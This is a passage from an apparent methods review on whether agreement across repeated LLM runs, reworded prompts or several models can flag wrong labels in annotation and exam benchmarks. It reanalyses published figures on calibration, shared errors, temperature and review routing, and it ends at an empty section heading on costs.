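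In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two models, or two prompts for the same model, on the same questions and ran every question 50 times at temperature 1.

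Ding computed the agreement share for each set of 50 runs and checked whether the majority answer was right. The two were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the Spearman coefficients were only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The GPQA coefficients were probably lower because each question has only three wrong options, while wrong answers to an AIME problem can scatter over hundreds of numbers. A codebook with a handful of labels is more like GPQA in this respect.

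GPT-4.1, the largest GPT model in the audit, had the highest average agreement share on GPQA (0.89) and the lowest correlation (0.20). Its agreement share was at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries (an entry is one student's 50 runs on one question), and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries.

The table applies a simple rule to Ding's GPQA averages. The user accepts answers with an agreement share of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to an expert. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

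| Model | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among the rest | Share of all errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

In every row, the rejected answers are wrong more often than the accepted ones, so the signal is informative. But for GPT-4.1, the expert would read 23% of the entries and see 29% of the errors, which is only slightly better than reading a random 23%. The rule works best for mini with a prompt that asks for reasoning first, where the expert would read 41% of the entries and see 61% of the errors. In the direct comparison of the two prompts, reasoning raised the accuracy of mini's majority answers from 52% to 58% and the correlation from 0.26 to 0.38, though the difference in correlation is borderline.

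Ding also reports the expected calibration error, which measures how far the agreement share is from the actual chance of being right. It sorts the answers into bins by agreement share and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{agr}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{agr}_b$ are the accuracy and the average agreement share in the bin. The error was 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.30 for mini on the same questions and 0.22 for mini with reasoning. GPT-4.1's error equals the difference between its average agreement share (0.89) and its accuracy (0.48), so the model must have been overconfident in practically every bin. A user with some labelled items could correct a constant gap by scaling the scores down, but this wouldn't help with routing because the items would stay in the same order.

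Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to see where the agreement on wrong answers comes from. For each question, they estimated the model's preference among the wrong options from the other students' runs and simulated independent draws with that preference. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong GPQA entries and 59–78% in wrong AIME entries. Most of the agreement on GPQA is therefore what one would expect from sampling a distribution that favours one wrong option. The agreement share detected wrong answers with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.85.

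In smaller models, agreement can be an even less reliable sign of a correct answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) put each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B 64 times at temperature 0.7. When at least three quarters of Qwen's runs agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 28% and 34% in the two groups with less agreement. For Llama, the group with the most agreement was the least accurate, at 28.6%, though it contained only 35 questions. Llama's single runs were right 27% of the time, and guessing would give 25%, so its agreement could reflect very little knowledge.

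Bahuguna also examined the probability of the answer letter within single runs. Even the Qwen runs that disagreed with the majority typically gave their chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. This fits the earlier point that runs diverge while the model writes its reasoning, before it reaches the label.

### The same errors from different students and models

Ding calls an answer confidently wrong if the agreement share is at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the runs are right. For GPT-4.1, 50% of the GPQA questions had a confidently wrong answer from at least one student, and 28% had one from every student who ran the question. The students wrote their own prompts, so a quirk of one wording can't explain these repeated errors. But an average of only 2.5 students ran each question under the same condition, so "every student" often means two or three people.

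Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, and ran them in the original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 chose the same option in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and mini for only 35%. Both models chose D too rarely, about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was listed there. After shuffling, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39% and mini's from 50% to 29%, although mini's confidence intervals overlap. If a prompt always lists the labels in the same order, some of the agreement between runs may come from a label's position.

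Ding then asked three Claude models from Anthropic 48 of the GPQA questions, ten times each. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had an agreement share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. About three quarters of its errors would therefore pass the rule in the table. Ding points out that Opus was less accurate than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58% against 63%), a difference of two questions. Both accuracy figures look strangely low, since GPQA was "clearly saturated" by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Ding asked for direct answers and had no control over the temperature, so the results probably understate what the Claude models can do.

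GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both missed, when about five would be expected from their general tendencies to pick certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on six of 12, which could be chance.

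Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. The questions allowed free-text answers, so the models had many more ways to be wrong, and Llama was five times larger than Qwen. Ding's result is more relevant to a codebook with three or four labels.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, the key lists B and all four models answered D. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often, and flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond items. Even those six may have correct keys, because GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to attract people without expert knowledge. Wrong keys would have to be far more common than this to explain why every student was confidently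 wrong on the same 28% of the questions.

The students in the audit did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with fixed versions and one standard prompt, using 48 questions and 20 runs each. The average agreement shares were 0.89 and 0.82, as before, and both models were right on 48% of the questions. GPT-4.1's greater overconfidence therefore seems real. Its weaker correlation is less certain, since the new coefficients were 0.35 and 0.41, a difference that chance could easily explain.

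### Stated confidence and a second model

Ding tested two alternatives to repeated runs on 50 GPQA questions with mini. One was stated confidence, the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100 that the model gave its own answers. The other was P(True), the probability that the model would call its own majority answer true when shown it. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for the agreement share, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

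Stated confidence seemed better than the agreement share by another measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Its score was 0.30, against 0.44 for the agreement share, and lower is better. But mini gave a readable rating on only 39 of the 50 questions, and those may have been easier. Averaging the ranks of the three signals lowered the calibration error to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone, while the correlation stayed at 0.30.

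Some newer models state their confidence more accurately. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and for GPT-5 at its standard setting, but 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A model with a low average calibration error can still make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six companies' models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of these answers, or about 50% under a revised scoring of the answers.

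Ding also simulated a cascade that sends questions with low agreement from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 34% for sending questions at random and 40% for using mini throughout. The cascade failed mainly because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini. Ding labels these three percentages as GPQA results, but they are lower than the GPQA accuracies above and look like averages over both question sets.

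Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a formula that separates the quality of the signal from the quality of the second opinion. If a share $g$ of the items goes to a second opinion, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = g\,\{e\,r - (1-e)\,h\}$$

where $e$ is the share of those items that were wrong, $r$ is the chance that the second opinion corrects a wrong answer, and $h$ is the chance that it spoils a right one. Take 100 flagged answers, of which 65 are wrong, as with GPT-4.1. If a second model corrects 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones, it fixes 13 and breaks 14. The formula applies equally to a human reviewer, such as the technician in the sleep-staging trial. Sethi reports an extreme case in which a signal based on reworded prompts separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.99, yet the system built on it got the same results as a single answer,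 with more than four times as many model calls.

Agreement was more useful for reducing the number of runs. When Ding simulated stopping once the answers converged, the average fell from 50 runs per question to 20, with no change in the error rate.

### More accurate models

GPT-4.1 was wrong on half of the GPQA questions, far more often than a usable classifier would be. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and company reports, which the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, such as with the options reordered or the text translated. They scored the consistency of the four answers as one minus normalised entropy. This differs from repeated classification because the input changes between runs.

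They counted 23,170 such sets of answers and accepted those with a consistency score of at least 0.8.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Rejected | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

The paper rightly stresses that 60% of all errors were among the accepted answers. Accepted answers were still usually right, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with 8.7% overall. A reviewer who read the rejected 10% would see 40% of the errors, whereas a random 10% would contain only about 10% of them.

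The paper also presents the result as robust because it hardly changes between thresholds of 0.6 and 1.0. With four answers, however, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59. On multiple-choice questions, all these thresholds therefore accept only the unanimous answers, so the result could not have changed.

Larger models may leave a greater share of their errors in the accepted group. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many consistent errors or slightly more. The improvement was therefore mostly in errors that label entropy could have caught.

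Ding's audit left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models in which the user can switch this reasoning on or off while keeping everything else the same. Each model answered every question eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same GPQA question matched 74–77% of the time, up from 61–65% with reasoning off. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons across five question sets.

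Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the five sets. Someone who accepts consistent answers would have fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to find by running the model again.

Evidence on the newest models is less direct. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), models judged where an AI agent's attempt at a task had gone wrong, three times for each of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 18 attempts, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models for 10 to 15 each, and the older OpenAI o3 for five. If this held for annotation, label entropy would flag fewer items with newer models, but 20 attempts are too few to show a trend.

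Accurate models are also difficult to test because they make few errors. Sethi tried an agreement signal on 60 school mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The signal could have led to a correction on at most four of the model's errors, but the planned statistical test required at least six changed outcomes, so even a perfect signal could not have produced a significant result. A researcher whose classifier is wrong on 2% of items would need 1,000 labelled items to see about 20 errors.

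### Naming organs in radiotherapy records

A study of medical records comes closer to ordinary classification. Before radiotherapy, hospital staff outline the organs on a scan and name each outline, and each hospital has its own naming habits. In *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models*, Thummerer, Maspero and colleagues (2025) had four models translate these names into standard ones. For example, "Niere bds", German shorthand for both kidneys, should become "Kidneys". The data covered 34,177 outlines with 1,094 distinct names from three Dutch and German hospitals, and hospital staff supplied the correct standard names.

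The team used temperature zero for the main test. To measure uncertainty, they ran each model ten more times at temperature 1 on only 30 names, 15 it had got right and 15 it had got wrong. They flagged a name if its label entropy was above zero. The counts below follow from the published detection rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong names flagged | Right names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
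| Llama 3.3 R1 | 95% | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The table omits DeepSeek V3 because its published figures conflict. The detection rates imply that the model's answers varied equally often on right and wrong names, which would make the correlation between entropy and error zero. The paper reports a correlation of 0.36.

Repeated runs detected most errors for the two models that reason before answering, and almost none for Llama 3.3, which does not. A model that writes only a name has little room to vary between runs. Llama 3.3 R1 is the same model after further training on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, so that training probably accounts for much of the difference. These results need not contradict Althoubi's, because Althoubi tested whether two wrong answers match, while Thummerer and colleagues tested whether any of the ten runs differs from the rest.

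The results look better than they would in practice because half of the sampled names had been misclassified. Among all 1,094 names, Llama 3.3 R1 would make about 55 errors. At the detection rates in the table, it would flag 37 of them along with about 139 correctly classified names, so about one flagged name in five would be wrong, compared with 10 of 12 in the sample. The unflagged names would still have an error rate of only 2%, compared with 5% for all names. The sample is also small, so DeepSeek R1's true detection rate, measured at 11 of 15 errors, could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

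Thummerer and colleagues compared label entropy with the model's own rating of its confidence as low, medium or high. Reduced confidence correlated with error at 0.39 for DeepSeek R1, 0.42 for Llama 3.3 R1 and 0.30 for Llama 3.3, while label entropy correlated with error at 0.70, 0.57 and 0.18. They conclude that entropy is the better predictor, but they computed the confidence correlations on all 1,094 names and the entropy correlations on the samples of 30, and this kind of correlation depends on how common errors are. If 5% of names were wrong instead of half, the detection rates for Llama 3.3 R1 would give an entropy correlation of about 0.32, below the 0.42 for self-rated confidence. Entropy would still be the better predictor for DeepSeek R1, provided that it really flags no correct names.

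For three of the four models, including both reasoning models, the most frequent error was answering "no match". This answer was always wrong because the team had already removed every outline without a standard name. A reviewer who read all the "no match" answers would find the most common type of error after a single run. Llama 3.3 R1 took 25 seconds per name, so running the whole list ten times would take about 76 hours on one graphics processor.

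### Models with under three billion parameters

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models small enough for a laptop on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. It measured token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token, averaged over the answer. Token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, for both right and wrong answers. Yet five sampled answers to the same question often differed. In one example, the model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.92 bits.

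These two measurements can't describe the same output, because if the model gave "D" a probability above 0.999, five samples would almost always be five Ds. The single answers were often only a few tokens long, while the five samples together used around 640 tokens, five times the maximum length of 128. The sampled answers were probably longer texts, so they had more chance to diverge before the model settled on a letter. If so, the study does not show that repeated sampling finds uncertainty that the token probabilities of the same text would miss.

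Mudgal sent the questions with high entropy to a larger model. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on average over the 35 combinations, and by as much as 50 points in two of them. The study doesn't compare this with sending the same number of randomly chosen questions, or with using the larger model for everything, so the gain may come mostly from the larger model. The choice of larger model had a big effect, as the same 360-million-parameter model gained 26 points on average with one and 3 points with another.

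Other details make the results hard to trust. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and one model scored 0% on a set with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%, almost certainly because the program misread the answers. The most informative case may be Gemma3-1B, which repeated its answers so consistently, right or wrong, that entropy gave no useful signal for routing.

### Why exam questions give worse results than human labels

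Accepted labels look much safer in the Boston study than in Ding's audit. About 99% of unanimous negative labels in the Boston study matched the human label, while almost half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers in Ding's audit were wrong. Much of that difference comes from the models' overall error rates. The table shows a hypothetical signal of fixed quality, in which 80% of right labels and 50% of wrong labels are unanimous.

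| Errors among all items | Errors among unanimous items | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 38% | 71% |

The signal misses half of the errors in every row. The accepted labels are nearly all right on an easy task, where the reviewer mostly reads correct labels, but they are still unreliable on a hard task, even though the reviewer finds many errors. The accuracy of the accepted labels is therefore a poor measure of the signal unless one also knows the overall error rate.

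The signal also missed a larger share of the errors on exam questions, so base rates don't fully explain the difference. In Boston, reviewing every report without a unanimous positive or negative label would have caught about 90% of the disagreements on substance misuse. One reason is that the model could label a doubtful report "inconclusive", which would have sent it to review even when all ten runs agreed, whereas the exam questions made the model choose one of four options.

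Models also make different kinds of mistakes on human-labelled texts and on GPQA Diamond. The human-labelled texts include many borderline cases, on which a second coder might have agreed with the model, and some models' labels vary more on these cases. GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that two expert reviewers both answered correctly, which removes most borderline items. Its writers also made the wrong options plausible, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to choose the same one repeatedly.

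Such mistakes do occur in annotation projects. In Relins and Birks's study of British police logs, for example, the substance misuse rule was repeatedly misread.

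## Other ways to produce disagreement: temperature, prompts and several models

The model that Relins and Birks used on British police logs repeatedly misapplied the rule on substance misuse. A few more runs would not have exposed the mistake, because repeating one prompt on one model varies only the random sampling. Rewording the rule might have exposed it if the mistake depended on a particular phrase. A second model might also have exposed it if that model applied the rule correctly.

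| What the researcher varies | Errors that can cause disagreement | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws only | Wrong labels that compete with another label in the model's probabilities | Wrong labels that have nearly all the probability |
| Temperature | The same errors, in larger or smaller numbers | The same, unless the temperature is very high |
| Wording of the prompt | Errors that depend on a phrase or on the order of the labels | Misreadings that survive every wording |
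| Model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models make |

### Temperature, stability and accuracy

Raising the temperature makes labels less stable, often with little effect on accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) measured stability and accuracy on 115 uses of the word "like" in British conversation. The models assigned each use one of four conversational functions, such as introducing speech ("the guy was like no no no"), or a fifth label for ordinary uses such as the verb. Three models classified the whole set more than once at temperatures between 0 and 2.

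At temperatures up to 1, GLM-5.1 was right on 86–88% of the uses, and the kappa between its runs was about 0.9. Given how common each label is, two runs with that kappa differ on about nine of the 115 uses. Each run contained about 15 errors, so two runs must have had at least six identical errors.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same labels in every run at temperatures 0 and 0.5, so label entropy would have been zero on all 115 uses, including those the model got wrong. At temperature 2 its kappa fell to 0.88, while its accuracy dropped only slightly. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was less stable throughout, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.80. Its accuracy rose modestly from temperature 0 to temperature 1, reaching 82.6%.

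High temperatures can also break the output. At 1.5, DeepSeek returned no usable labels and 28 of GLM-5.1's 345 responses failed, largely because the models' output no longer followed the required data format. A router should discard these failures, because counting them as disagreement would flag formatting problems instead of difficult texts.

*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports a similar pattern. GPT-4.1's macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.657 at temperature 0 and 0.650 at 1.5. Over the same range, the consistency of Mistral Large's labels fell from 0.973 to 0.828 in one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. The paper recommends a temperature of 0.5 or lower when reproducibility matters, but lower temperatures leave less variation for label entropy to measure.

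Neither pattern shows that a higher temperature improves the signal. For a model that writes its label directly, the extra splits appear on items where it gives one label a higher probability. A researcher would need reference labels to find out whether the model misclassifies those items more often.

The temperature setting may also affect some models less than users expect. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) had four models rate 400 commit messages, which describe changes to code, three times at each of five temperatures. The three open models became less stable as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. GPT-4, accessed through OpenAI's servers, varied by about the same amount at every setting, including zero.

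### Why labels change at temperature zero

In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list four reasons why the same request can return different labels. One is deliberate sampling, which temperature zero removes. The others are numerical rounding, silent updates to the model, and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks. They illustrate the problem with sentiment labels for corporate filings and examine its effect on regressions that use those labels. They advise treating a model's labels as draws from a distribution, even at temperature zero.

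Rounding matters because a computer that rounds after each addition can get different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. If it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the computer groups its additions. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request ends up in.

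These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. A label that changes at temperature zero is therefore a sign of a close decision somewhere in the output. If the model writes its reasons first, that decision may have been about an early word in the explanation. A label that doesn't change is weaker evidence that no decision was close, because the requests may have been processed in similar batches.

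Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, call the leftover randomness a model's "background temperature". Some providers let users fix the random seed, but *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee identical output either. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes the result independent of the batch. With this software, one open model produced identical output in 1,000 runs, but the system processed about 61.5% less text in a given time.

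Ten runs in quick succession probably all use the same version of the model, so their entropy can't show whether a later, unannounced update will change how the text is labeled. If a project spreads its runs over several weeks, an update partway through can make stable items look uncertain.

### Rewording the prompt

Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect than repeating it. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small changes, such as rephrasing the prompt or switching models, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They identify five sources of instability:

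- **Construct specification:** if the definition of a category is vague, the model may rely on surface features such as fluent or promotional language.
- **Interface effects:** the wording, layout and order of the options affect the answer.
- **Model preferences:** different models lean towards different answers.
- **Output extraction:** the label can depend on how the software reads it from the model's reply.
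- **System-level aggregation:** the final result depends on how the researcher combines the outputs.

Repeated classification keeps the definition, the wording and the model the same, so it can't reveal instability from these three sources. In Camuffo and colleagues' protocol, researchers set the number of prompts, runs per prompt and models. Running every combination of three prompts, five runs per prompt and two models, for example, would take 30 calls per item.

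They also explain why stable mistakes can matter even when they are infrequent. A model that is 95% accurate can still bias a regression if its errors are related to the variables in it. Suppose a model consistently misses homelessness in reports from one police district. A researcher comparing districts would find a difference that doesn't exist, and the label entropy would be zero on all the misclassified reports.

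Labels that change with the prompt seem to be wrong more often, as in the tests on financial questions by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova. But most of the errors in those tests were among the stable answers, and in Ding's audit GPT-4.1 made some of the same errors with every student's wording.

Rewording can also change the task by accident. Suppose one prompt asks whether a resident is reporting a fault, and another asks whether the resident sounds dissatisfied. The polite message about the street lamp might get "complaint" in every run of the first prompt and "request" in every run of the second. The labels from each prompt have zero entropy, but the pooled labels have an entropy of 1 bit. This disagreement reveals a gap in the codebook if the codebook doesn't say how to treat polite fault reports. Otherwise, one of the prompts is a bad paraphrase, and the disagreement doesn't measure how difficult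 the message is.

Some prompt changes produce little disagreement. He et al. gave models profiles of individual education experts, including their writing and PhD dissertations, and asked the models to imitate those experts. The labels varied much less between personas than between models from different companies.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that models whose answers remain consistent across related prompts can be more prone to certain mistakes, which is a risk when choosing a model for its consistency. They asked ten leading models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the edited question. In another, it gives an example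 of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid.

They compared this consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so an increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

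Routing, however, depends on comparing items labelled by the same model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it was especially prone to mistakes about that concept. But the 95% interval, from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, is too wide to rule out a useful relation in either direction.

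The comparison between models is also limited because it covers only ten, and the association became much weaker when the researchers removed one of the 12 tests, a test of whether a model endorses its own incomplete reasoning. Some models may also score as consistent because they tend to approve whatever they are shown. Agreeing with one's own earlier output is also different from giving the same label ten times. The study is a good reason not to pick a model for its consistency alone, but it is only indirect evidence about label entropy.

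### Entropy across five models

Several studies calculate entropy from the labels of different models, with one vote per model. In *Constructing Reliable Social Networks from Conversational Data*, Kim, Jin and Jeon (2025) had five models classify 4,235 utterances from a third-grade mathematics class. The categories covered students explaining their own ideas, students engaging with someone else's, and everything else. The current version of the paper uses models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

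All the models agreed on 71% of the utterances. Kim and colleagues marked the 5% with the highest entropy as priorities for review, which put the threshold at 1.37 bits, the entropy of a 3–1–1 split. No expert reviewed these utterances, so the study doesn't show whether their labels were wrong more often.

Kim and colleagues also tested the same method on TalkMoves, a collection of classroom talk that already had human reference labels in five categories, so this second test does provide evidence on errors. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

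| Vote of the five models | Utterances | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,889 | 597 | 12% |
| Split | 2,105 | 974 | 46% |

Someone who reviewed every split vote would read 30% of the utterances and see 62% of the errors. Reviewing only 5%, as in the first dataset, would cover at most 22% of the errors, even if every reviewed label was wrong. The results may be slightly too optimistic, because the researchers developed the prompt using a small labelled sample from TalkMoves.

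The majority label was right 77.5% of the time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash alone was right 80.7%. A researcher who already knows which model is best could therefore keep that model's labels and use the other four only to flag doubtful cases.

### Adding stated confidence

*Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) tests whether models' self-reported confidence improves on entropy across models. Five models each made one prediction per item about the outcomes of 390 US Supreme Court cases, the partisanship of 645 news articles and the medical specialties of 1,000 clinical transcripts. To measure confidence, Zhao and Liu prompted each model for "the risk that you will be punished if this prediction is wrong".

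Higher entropy went with lower accuracy in all three tasks, but the correlations were weak, at −0.20 for the legal cases, −0.27 for the news articles and −0.18 for the medical transcripts. Stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than entropy did for the news articles (0.43), but less strongly for the other two (about 0.11 and 0.10).

Combining the signals helped only a little, even though Zhao and Liu chose the weights that worked best for each task. Compared with using the better single signal, combining them raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.24 for legal cases, from 0.43 to 0.46 for news and by less than 0.01 for medical transcripts. The improvements of 6.6% to 113.7% reported in the paper's abstract are relative to confidence alone.

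Zhao and Liu then sorted the texts into three tiers by the combined score and proposed that humans check 15% of the high tier, 60% of the middle tier and 95% of the low tier. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of errors a reviewer would see under this plan, based on the published accuracy in each tier.

| Texts | Accuracy in high, middle and low tiers | Share reviewed | Share of errors reviewed |
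|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court cases | 78%, 69%, 51% | 56% | 66% |
| News articles | 96%, 76%, 50% | 54% | 81% |
| Medical transcripts | 86%, 33%, 57% | 53% | 66% |

The paper reports a 44.6% reduction in review work, but this follows from the chosen review rates and the sizes of the tiers. At those rates, a reviewer would read more than half of the legal and medical texts and catch two thirds of the errors, compared with a little over half if the same number of texts were checked at random. The middle medical tier was also much less accurate than the low one, so the score put many of the worst labels in the wrong tier.

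### Using disagreement to improve the codebook

He and colleagues used disagreement between models to direct experts' work on a codebook that defines 29 kinds of tutoring move in transcripts of online mathematics lessons. They had six models from six companies label 6,595 utterances with an early version of the codebook. They then calculated the entropy of the six votes for each utterance and averaged it for each label.

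Two experts then labelled 120 disputed utterances and explained each decision. They saw neither the models' votes nor the label that had led to an utterance's selection. GPT-5.6 Sol used their labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook. The six models then applied the new codebook to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 53.4% with the early codebook and 57.8% with a codebook that the experts had revised by hand over six months.

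The models made the most errors on the labels they disagreed about. The table gives the F1 score for labels with high, medium and low disagreement.

| Codebook | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.295 | 0.546 | 0.660 |
| Six months of expert revision | 0.429 | 0.581 | 0.667 |
| Rewritten from 120 expert explanations | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.727 |

The disagreement scores came from different transcripts, so this is a prediction rather than a description of the test data. But it applies to whole labels, and a router has to choose individual items. He and colleagues also checked 825 single utterances with three of the models, and accuracy generally fell as disagreement rose.

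Accuracy depended heavily on how the experts gave their input. When they answered general questions about the disputed cases, the best version of the codebook reached 60.5% accuracy. When they edited changes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already proposed, accuracy stayed between 52.0% and 53.7%, about the same as with the early codebook. The model's own rewrite, without any expert input, scored 53.1%. Disagreement between the models could help find an unclear boundary, but someone still had to decide where to draw it.

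The labelling took each expert less than three hours, compared with an estimated 300 hours each for the original project. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the same two experts had already spent six months on the original project and knew the material well. The study also had no comparison group of randomly chosen utterances. Explaining 120 random cases might have improved the codebook too, so choosing cases by entropy may not account for all of the gain.

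### Ten runs or ten models

No published test appears to compare K runs of one model with one run of each of K models on the same items and count the errors each design finds. Nakamura and colleagues came closest. Disagreement across their 13 models followed human disagreement much more closely than disagreement across repeated runs did, but the two designs used different numbers of votes, and the study compared them against human disagreement rather than error.

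A fair test would give the single model and the panel the same number of calls and send the same number of items from each to expert review. It would also have to measure separately which items are flagged and how accurate the final labels are, because using several models can change both. In Kim and colleagues' test, for example, the panel's split votes were a useful signal, but its label was less accurate than the best model's.

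### Errors that models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies that found highly correlated errors among leading models, and Ding found that GPT-4.1 and some Claude models often chose the same wrong option.

The TalkMoves results suggest how much models' errors can overlap. Each of the five models was wrong on between 19% and 26% of the utterances. All five gave the same wrong label to about 597 of the 6,994 utterances. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about five.

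Shared training data is only one possible reason. Some utterances are harder than others for any reader, and if the reference label is wrong, all five models can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Tichý and colleagues found that models of very different quality confused the same functions of "like", and attributed this largely to irregular punctuation and speakers talking over each other. In a separate set of 318 grammatical constructions, they found two wrong reference labels and 15 that were arguably ambiguous.

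Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap somewhat. He and colleagues found substantially more variation between companies than within one. Among Kim and colleagues' five models, the two that agreed most were both from Google (kappa 0.71), but even the pair that agreed least reached 0.63. Shared errors limit what a panel can find, but it can still find some errors, since nearly half of the split votes on TalkMoves were wrong.

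A check that doesn't rely on another language model can catch some of the shared errors. When Tichý and colleagues had models match Old English words to their dictionary headwords, a simple program looked up each answer in a dictionary. If the word wasn't there, the program corrected the spelling or asked the model to choose again from similar entries. It flagged 3,418 of 36,998 answers, correcting 2,715 wrong ones and making 220 right ones wrong, so at least 79% of the flagged answers were wrong to begin with. The program can't detect a real headword that is wrong in context, and most codebooks have no equivalent of a dictionary.

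### What each design costs

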